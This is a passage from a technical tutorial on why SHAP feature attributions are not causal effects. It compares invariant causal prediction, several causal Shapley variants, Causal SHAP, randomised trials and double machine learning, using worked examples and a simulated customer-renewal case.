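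Attributions don't preserve this trace. In the uniform example, after scaling both variables to variance 1, the best prediction of either one is 0.71 times the other. A feature therefore gets the same SHAP score for the same value whether it causes the target or results from it. The information about direction is in the prediction errors, but SHAP divides up only the predictions.

### Data from several environments

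Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, compares data from different environments, such as hospitals or years. If the environments don't act on Y directly and there are no hidden common causes, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. The method tests every set of features for this invariance and reports only the features common to all the sets that pass.

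Suppose the true graph is X1 → Y → X2, and the inhaled dose X1 has a variance of 1 in the first hospital and 4 in the second.

| Features in the set | What stays the same or changes | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| none | the variance of Y rises from 1 to 2.08 | no |
| X1 | the slope stays 0.6 and the error variance 0.64 | yes |
| X2 | the slope rises from 0.80 to 0.98 | no |
| X1 and X2 | the slopes stay 0.281 and 0.665 | yes |

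Two sets pass, and X1 is the only feature in both, so the method reports it as a cause. It doesn't report X2, which ranks first in the attributions. The last row also shows why an attribution that agrees across hospitals isn't evidence of causation. The best predictor is the same function in both hospitals, so each patient's features contribute the same amounts relative to a fixed reference point, but X2 still has no effect on Y.

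If the second hospital differed only in how it treats fever, the distribution of Y would not change. The empty set would pass, and the method would report no causes. The method can identify causes only if the distribution of Y differs between environments, and its result is inconclusive otherwise.

Invariance means that Y is conditionally independent of the environment given the chosen features, so Shah and Peters's theorem applies if those features are continuous, even though the environment is only a label. If a test misses a real difference between environments, an extra set passes and the method reports fewer causes, but this adds no false ones. If the test wrongly rejects the set of true causes, the method may report a false cause. The guarantee against false causes therefore depends on the test's level, which analysts can usually control only by assuming a form for the regression, such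 as linear with Gaussian noise. If that form is badly wrong, or if the environment acts on Y directly, often no set passes, which is a useful warning.

### Shapley values for a known graph

If the analyst already knows the causal graph, there are several ways to include it in a Shapley value. They answer different questions.

- **Asymmetric Shapley values**, by Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige, use the value function of conditional SHAP, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.
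- **Causal Shapley values** use v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Here the intervention acts on the real features, so setting one also changes the features it affects.
- **do-Shapley values**, by Yonghan Jung and colleagues, use v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].
- **cc-Shapley values**, by Martin and Haufe, average E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]. The analyst observes the feature X_j but intervenes on the features in S.

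The first two explain the model's output f. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values differ only in whether they concern the predictive model or the process that generates Y. The next table lists the scores from all four methods at the point (1, 1) in the worked dataset. Each cell gives X1's score, then X2's.

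| True graph | Asymmetric | Causal | do-Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y → X2 | 0.600, 0.346 | 0.440, 0.506 | 0.600, 0 | 0.600, 0.573 |
| X2 → Y → X1 | 0.146, 0.800 | 0.213, 0.733 | 0, 0.800 | 0.373, 0.800 |
| X1 ← Y → X2 | 0.373, 0.573 | 0.281, 0.665 | 0, 0 | 0.600, 0.800 |

Only do-Shapley values give zero to every feature that has no effect on Y. In the first row, the fever (X2) affects only the model's estimate of severity, but that effect gives it a higher causal Shapley value than X1.

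### How the methods share credit

Even with the right graph, a do-Shapley value may not equal the feature's effect. In the earlier example, salt raises blood pressure, which damages the heart. For a patient whose salt intake and blood pressure are both 1 above average, do-Shapley gives each a score of 0.5, although raising everyone's salt intake by 1 would raise heart damage by 1. Averaging splits the effect between the cause and the variable that transmits it. To report the effect of salt, one can use v({salt}) − v(∅), which is 1, without averaging.

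*Causal Shapley Values* separates each score into a direct part, from changing the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect part, from the resulting changes in other features. In the first row of the table, X1's score of 0.440 is 0.281 direct and 0.160 indirect, up to rounding. Marginal SHAP includes only the direct part. The paper illustrates the difference with a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal SHAP gives identical explanations for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 degrees, although that temperature is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

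If season affects temperature, asymmetric Shapley values give season full credit for its indirect effect, while causal Shapley values give it half. *Causal Shapley Values* leaves the choice between them to context, but points out a weakness of the asymmetric version. For a model that computes the exclusive-or of two fair coins, each coin normally gets a score of 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second changes nothing in the data, but the asymmetric scores change to 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second.

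Sun and colleagues propose intervening on single arrows instead of whole features. Their method passes a feature's value along one arrow at a time, and a feature's score is the sum over its outgoing arrows. Let X1 be uniform between 0 and 1, let X2 be X1 plus a second independent draw from the same range, and let the model output the larger of the two, which is always X2. At the input (1, 2), the output is 1 above its average. Half of that excess comes from X1 and half from the part of X2 that X1 doesn't explain. The arrow-based scores are 0.5 and 0.5, while causal Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.75, because they credit X2 with some of what it inherited from X1. (The paper itself reports 1.5 and 0.5 for its method. It starts from an output of zero, although its definition requires starting from the average output, which is 1.)

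In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the arrow-based scores were closest to a benchmark on every dataset. On US census data, a neural network's scores had a mean absolute error of 0.12, against 0.21 for causal Shapley values. But Sun and colleagues computed the benchmark from the same assumed graph as the scores, by splitting features into copies with one outgoing arrow each. A wrong arrow would distort both the benchmark and the scores, so comparing them couldn't reveal the error. They also say they aim to explain predictions, not to estimate causal effects.

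### When the data determine a do-Shapley value

Knowing the graph isn't always enough to compute E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] from observational data. The effect must also be identifiable from the graph and the data together. Janzing and colleagues describe a favourable case in which a hidden variable Z affects X1, X2 and X3, and these three features affect Y. Z distorts the relation between X1 and Y only through X2 and X3, which the data include. One can therefore predict Y from all three features, set X1 to the desired value and average over the natural distribution of X2 and X3:

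E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = average of E[Y | x1, X2, X3] over X2 and X3.

This is the value function of marginal SHAP for an optimal model. In this graph, the question about the model and the question about the world have the same answer. The answers differ if X1 affects X2, because averaging over the natural distribution of X2 then removes the part of X1's effect that passes through X2.

If Z also affected Y directly, the formula would fail, possibly badly. In the earlier drug example, where a hidden common cause was possible, the effect on recovery could be anything from −25 to +75 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues report that the identification theorem for do-Shapley values needs the causal order of the features and doesn't cover a feature that shares a hidden cause with Y. Every combination of values in the calculation must also occur in the data. When these conditions hold, methods such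 as double machine learning can estimate the effect from a finite sample.

### cc-Shapley and the breakfast example

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley to remove collider bias. In their example, a patient with a glucose reading of 129 has a 15 percent probability of diabetes. That probability falls almost to zero once the doctor learns that the patient ate a breakfast with a carbohydrate intake of 110. The ordinary Shapley value of the breakfast is half of that drop, about −0.075.

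When scoring the breakfast in cc-Shapley, the analyst sets the reading to 129 instead of observing it. This removes both arrows into the reading, so breakfast and diabetes stay independent and the breakfast gets a score of exactly zero. The reading still gets −0.075, because knowing about the breakfast makes the reading more informative. The two scores no longer add up to the full change of −0.15, so cc-Shapley doesn't satisfy local accuracy.

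Martin and Haufe compared other methods on the same example. Causal Shapley values still gave large breakfasts negative scores. This is correct for the model, which lowers its estimate after a large breakfast. do-Shapley gave both features zero because neither causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe regard this as a drawback because the reading is informative about the disease. But for someone who wants to know what causes diabetes, zero is the right answer, and cc-Shapley's non-zero score for the reading would mislead.

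Their largest experiment used 3,000 random linear models with eight features and non-Gaussian noise. They compared one feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient in the context of a second feature. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it changed the coefficient considerably, but intervening on it did not. They learned the graphs with DirectLiNGAM instead of needing them in advance, but the simulated data met all of that method's assumptions.

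In a second experiment, on synthetic patients, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave it negative scores and cc-Shapley values gave it positive ones. In a third, on measured protein concentrations, one protein had a slightly positive association with the target. Its ordinary Shapley value was mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley value was positive. This last result shows only that cc-Shapley stays closer to the simple association. Without an intervention on the protein, we can't tell whether the score or the graph is right.

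The method depends heavily on the graph. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that the breakfast and the reading both cause diabetes. Setting the reading then no longer separates the breakfast from the disease, and for the same patient the breakfast's cc-Shapley value becomes about −0.17, which is worse than its ordinary Shapley value. In this case the data give a reason to doubt the graph, because breakfast and diabetes are independent, and the wrong graph can explain that only if effects cancel out.

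### A graph learned from the same data

Analysts rarely know the causal graph. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn it from the same dataset they use for the attribution. Their method has four steps.

1. The PC algorithm infers the graph and leaves ambiguous arrows undirected.
2. An algorithm called IDA estimates the effect along each arrow for the different graphs in the equivalence class.
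3. The method computes causal Shapley values and multiplies each by the feature's share of the total estimated effect on Y.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The first step is subject to every limit on causal discovery from observational data. The tests need assumptions to have any power, near-cancellations can remove real arrows, and Ng and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables. For the worked dataset, the PC algorithm can only return X1 – Y – X2 without directions. IDA preserves this uncertainty by returning a set of possible effects for each feature, 0.6 or 0 for X1 and 0.8 or 0 for X2. Causal SHAP then replaces the possible effects along each arrow with their mean. Over the three possible graphs, the means are 0.2 for X1 and 0.27 for X2, and neither is the correct effect in any of the graphs.

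The third step causes problems even if the graph is right. Suppose the model is f = 2A + B, where A and B are independent causes of Y with effects of 2 and 1, and both have an average of zero. At A = B = 1, ordinary SHAP gives 2 and 1. Causal SHAP multiplies these by 2/3 and 1/3 and rescales, which gives 2.4 and 0.6, so it counts the strength of each effect twice. At A = 1 and B = −4, the weighted scores sum to zero, so the rescaling step divides by zero.

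The evaluation could hardly have detected a wrong arrow, because its two synthetic datasets lack the ambiguity that makes the worked dataset hard. In one, smoking and stress are independent and both affect lung cancer risk and coffee drinking. In the other, diet and sleep are independent and both affect body mass index, which affects two further variables. Unshielded colliders determine the direction of every arrow in both graphs.

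Causal SHAP correctly gave coffee a score of zero, while marginal SHAP gave it 1.82. But this difference partly reflects a poor model. Coffee adds nothing to the prediction of cancer risk once smoking and stress are known, so an optimal model would ignore it, and its marginal SHAP score would also be zero. The reported "root mean squared error" of 0.0167 is actually a sum of squared errors over smoking and stress, which leaves out coffee, the only feature that isn't a cause.

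For real data, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of their scores and measured how quickly its predictions improved. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.8594 (the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it). The next best method reached 0.8589, but results varied by about 0.02 between runs. This test also favors features that predict the outcome well, whether they are its causes or its effects. In the infection example, a method that ranked fever first would do very well on it.

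### Randomised experiments

An experiment can answer the causal question without an attribution. The researcher raises X1 by 1 for a randomly chosen half of the participants and compares the average Y of the two groups. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including unrecorded causes, so the difference estimates the total effect of X1 on Y. This requires neither a causal graph nor the faithfulness assumption. The researcher also doesn't need to condition on other variables, so a permutation test has a guaranteed level at every sample size.

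Two such trials distinguish the three graphs of the worked dataset. If raising X1 changes Y, the graph is X1 → Y → X2. If raising X2 changes Y, it is X2 → Y → X1. If neither changes Y, it is X1 ← Y → X2.

With 50 people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.2. A test at the 5 percent level would detect an effect of 0.6 about 85 percent of the time and an effect of 0.8 about 98 percent of the time. So an experiment with 200 participants can usually settle a causal question that passive data can't, even with a billion observations.

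Experiments have assumptions too, but researchers can detect many violations. They can count the participants who drop out or ignore their assignment, and check whether the groups differed at the start. It is harder to detect whether the treatment changed something besides X1 or whether participants influenced one another. The result is also limited to the people and range of values in the trial. It is an average effect, which can hide opposite effects in different people, as in the drug and mutation example.

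Randomising a feature doesn't make its attribution causal. If researchers randomly assign salt intake, record blood pressure afterwards and train the best possible model to predict heart damage from both, salt still gets a marginal SHAP score of zero, although the trial shows that it causes heart damage. The researchers can estimate the effect by subtracting the average heart damage in one group from that in the other.

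## Carry out the procedure on a case with known causes

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, simulates a business case in which the code sets the true effect of every feature. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who helped create SHAP, imagine a company that uses a model to predict which customers will renew their subscriptions. A second team wants to use the same model to decide how to keep more customers.

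### The simulated customers

The simulation has 10,000 customers and eight recorded features. Five of them matter most here:

- **economy**, the health of the customer's regional economy, from 0 to 1;
- **discount**, the fraction taken off the price at renewal, from 0 to 0.5;
- **ad spend**, the advertising money spent on the customer;
- **usage**, the share of days on which the customer uses the product;
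- **last upgrade**, the time since the last product upgrade, from 0 to 20.

The other three are sales calls, interactions with the customer and bugs reported. The dataset omits two other variables that affect renewal: how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into.

The code sets the log odds of renewal to

The formula is 1.26 × need + 0.70 × economy + 0.56 × usage + 0.35 × discount + 2.8 / (last upgrade + 1) + 0 × ad spend + other terms.

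About 30 percent of customers renew. In the causal graph, economy has a single arrow, into renewal. Usage and last upgrade each have arrows into ad spend and renewal. Product need has arrows into renewal, discount, usage and bugs reported.

Dillon and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on the eight recorded features, using trees with at most two successive splits. SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the top three. Their code gives the SHAP software no background dataset, so for tree models the software fills in absent features according to how many training customers went down each branch. This only roughly approximates conditional SHAP.

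The second team wants to know what happens to renewals if the company changes something, which is a question about the world. The table shows the results for three features.

| | Economy | Ad spend | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score as the feature rises | rises | rises | falls |
| True effect on the log odds, from lowest to highest value | +0.70 | 0 | +0.175 |
| Depends on renewal by itself | yes | yes | yes |
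| Depends on renewal given the other seven features | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the graph | direct cause, no confounder | not a cause, shares two recorded causes with renewal | direct cause, shares a hidden cause with renewal |
| Verdict | causal reading correct | adjustment removes the false effect | the data can't determine the effect |

Economy and discount have the same pattern of dependence, so the dependence statements can't explain why one attribution is right and the other has the wrong sign.

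### Economy

The SHAP scores for economy follow its true effect closely. Economy is unrelated to the other features, so the analyst doesn't have to condition on them and can use a permutation test, which needs no further assumptions. Economy's correlation with renewal is only about 0.07, but with 10,000 customers that is about seven standard errors from zero.

One customer's renewal can't change a regional economy, so any causal effect between the two must run from economy to renewal. The other possible explanation for their association is a common cause. Dillon and colleagues group the features by how much their information about renewal overlaps, and economy overlaps with none of the others, so a recorded confounder is unlikely. The grouping gives no evidence about unrecorded ones. In reality, a region full of technology firms might have both a strong economy and a greater need for the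 product. The simulation has no such link, but an analyst working with real data would have to argue that none exists.

If that argument holds, the analyst can learn more than a yes or no from the model. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction at each value of one feature. Molnar and colleagues say this plot can be interpreted as the average causal effect if the model performs well and controlling for the other features removes all confounding without adding new bias.

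### Ad spend and double machine learning

Ad spend has no effect on renewal, but its SHAP scores rise with spending because of how the company decides what to spend. Ad spend roughly equals usage, plus 2 for customers who last upgraded less than one unit of time ago and plus 1 for those who last upgraded between one and two units ago. A single split on ad spend can therefore pick out recently upgraded customers. Through the upgrade term alone, customers who upgraded less than one unit ago have log odds of renewal that are on average 1.64 higher than those of customers who upgraded two or more units ago. Gradient boosting favours simple models, so it uses ad spend as a summary of two real causes, usage and time since the last upgrade.

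Once usage and last upgrade are known, ad spend adds no information about renewal. The dataset includes usage and last upgrade, so the analyst can adjust for them. Dillon and colleagues do this with double machine learning. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) developed this three-step method for estimating one effect while adjusting flexibly for many other variables.

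1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders, without ad spend.
3. Regress the prediction errors for renewal on the prediction errors for ad spend.

If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrade date would suggest should renew more often than expected. In symbols, the method assumes

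Y = θD + g(X) + U and D = m(X) + V,

where D is ad spend, X the confounders, g and m unknown functions, and U and V noise. The slope θ is the average product of the two prediction errors divided by the average square of the errors for ad spend. The numerator is the quantity that the generalised covariance measure tests, so the p-value relies on the same condition, that the two regressions are accurate enough.

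Training one flexible model for θD + g(X) and reading off θ gives a biased estimate, because flexible models smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise. The smoothing leaves systematic errors in g, which affect θ because ad spend depends on X. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, this approach with a random forest was badly biased. Predicting D as well removed nearly all of the bias, because the bias then depends only on the product of the two models' errors.

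The method also needs cross-fitting. The analyst fits the models on one half of the customers, computes the prediction errors on the other half, swaps the halves and averages the results. Otherwise the errors would be too small for any customers whose renewals a model had memorised.

For ad spend, Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other features and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This is the right answer, but the test provides only weak support for it. After a perfect adjustment, the only variation left in ad spend is a small random factor in the spending rule, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The slope would have a standard error of about 0.3, so the test would usually miss even an effect of 50 percentage points per unit of ad spend. A less accurate model for ad spend leaves more variation, which reduces the standard error. But the additional variation comes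 from usage and last upgrade, so the result depends on how well the renewal model captured their influence. A report should therefore include the confidence interval for the slope as well as the p-value.

### Which features to control for

*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) warns against "bad controls", variables such as colliders that introduce bias when an analyst adjusts for them. This makes it risky to follow the advice of Dillon and colleagues, who say that controlling for a feature is generally the safer option when the analyst is uncertain. In simulations for *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021), double machine learning outperformed a simple lasso only when the data contained no bad controls.

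In the infection example, double machine learning that controls for fever estimates the effect of virus dose on severity as 0.281, less than half the true effect of 0.6. If severity instead caused both dose and fever, the method would still return 0.281, even though the true effect would be zero.

Sales calls pose a similar problem in the subscription case. Each call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27, of which 0.105 comes from the extra interactions it produces. Controlling for interactions removes that part. This is correct for someone who wants only the remaining effect, but a manager deciding whether to make more calls needs the total effect.

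### Discount

The model predicts that customers with larger discounts are less likely to renew, although discounts slightly increase renewal. The sales force gives larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested in the product. On average, a customer with a need of −1 gets a discount 5.8 percentage points larger than a customer with a need of 0. The larger discount raises the log odds of renewal by 0.02, while the lower need reduces them by 1.26.

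Discount looks fairly independent of the other recorded features in the chart of overlapping information, much as economy does, so the chart doesn't reveal the problem. Double machine learning also fails. With the seven other features as controls, it estimated a large negative effect, because usage and bugs reported contain some information about product need, but not enough to remove its influence.

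More data wouldn't help, because another causal model fits the records equally well, as in the worked dataset. A second simulation, without hidden variables, could draw the other seven features from their observed joint distribution, then the discount from its observed distribution given those seven, and then renewal from its observed probability given all eight. In that simulation, discounts really would reduce renewals.

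*When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a statistical test for unmeasured confounding. Any such test needs assumptions that exclude alternatives like the second simulation. Even if the test correctly detects the confounding, the effect of the discount remains unknown.

What the analyst can still report is a range. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) prove that the error from omitting a hidden variable is at most

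S × √( R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ).

Here S is the standard deviation of the outcome's prediction errors divided by the standard deviation of the feature's prediction errors. The analyst can compute S from the data. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in the feature that the hidden variable explains, and R²_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome. The analyst has to supply both R² values from outside knowledge.

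In the earlier smoking example, smoking and disease were uncorrelated because a hidden common cause cancelled the effect of smoking. That cause explained 81 percent of the variation in smoking and 12.2 percent of the variation in disease that smoking left unexplained. With S = 1, the bound is 0.72. The estimate is zero, so the true effect lies between −0.72 and 0.72. Its actual value was 0.72. Product need explains about a third of the variation in discounts, but only someone who has read the code knows that.

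To learn how discounts affect renewal, the company could record product need, or something close to it, or set discounts at random. A 50 percent discount raises the renewal rate by just under 3 percentage points compared with no discount, so a trial would need between 4,000 and 5,000 customers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. If the company can't assign discounts at random, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness, for example by comparing customers just above and just below a revenue threshold that determines who gets an offer.

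### How to word the result

Sarpong and Commey list three sentences that they say have appeared in published papers. The table shows them rewritten for the subscription case, with made-up numbers.

| Common sentence | Supported version |
|---|---|
| "Feature i caused the prediction f(x) > 0." | Setting this customer's economy score to the average, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the predicted probability of renewal from 60 to 55 percent. |
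| "Increasing feature i by 1 unit would change the prediction by φᵢ units." | Changing the discount entered for this customer from 10 to 20 percent lowers the predicted probability by 3 points. We did not estimate how a larger discount would affect the customer's decision. |
| "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon." | Dropping discount and refitting raises the error on new customers more than dropping economy does. We did not compare their effects on renewal. |

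Sarpong and Commey say that none of the three claims is supported without strong assumptions about the process that generated the data. This is too strict for the first two, which are about the model, so we can check them by running it. The second is still usually false, because a SHAP score isn't the effect of adding one unit. For discount, adding one unit would also mean a 100% discount, which is twice the largest in the data.

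The third sentence does need causal assumptions. Discount ranks first in the SHAP chart, but economy's true effect over its full range is four times as large.

A causal claim is acceptable if it includes its assumptions. For ad spend, one could write, "Assuming the recorded features include every common cause of ad spend and renewal, and none is a consequence of either, we found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal." The interval for the slope should follow. For discount, one can write only that larger discounts go with lower renewal among customers who are alike on the other seven features, and that the sales force's habits could explain this.

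### What a reviewer should look for

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items, which cover the model and its output, how the study defines features and their absence, the sampling settings, and the checks on the attribution. It doesn't include a causal graph. The closest item is the last, where a study reports which known failure modes apply. Their list of failure modes includes causal misinterpretation, but in their own example, a credit-risk model, they report only the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio. A study could follow this example closely and still conclude that discounts cause customers to leave.

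For a causal claim, a reviewer should also find the following five points, shown here for ad spend.

- **The question.** The company wants to know whether renewals would change if it spent more on advertising, which is a question about the world.
- **The dependence measured.** The test concerns ad spend and renewal given the seven other features. Any SHAP score comes with its version.
- **The test's assumption.** Both regressions are accurate enough, and the study names the models it used. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, reanalysed data from an online labour market and found that reasonable choices of model can lead to qualitatively different conclusions.
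- **The graph assumptions.** The controls include every common cause of ad spend and renewal, and none of them is a consequence of either.
- **The source of the arrow directions.** The marketing department sets the budget from usage and upgrade records before the renewal date. In other studies the source might be an experiment, or a discovery method with its own assumptions.

In the discount analysis, a reviewer would object to the fourth point. The company's staff had explained that they give larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and the dataset doesn't record how interested each customer seemed.
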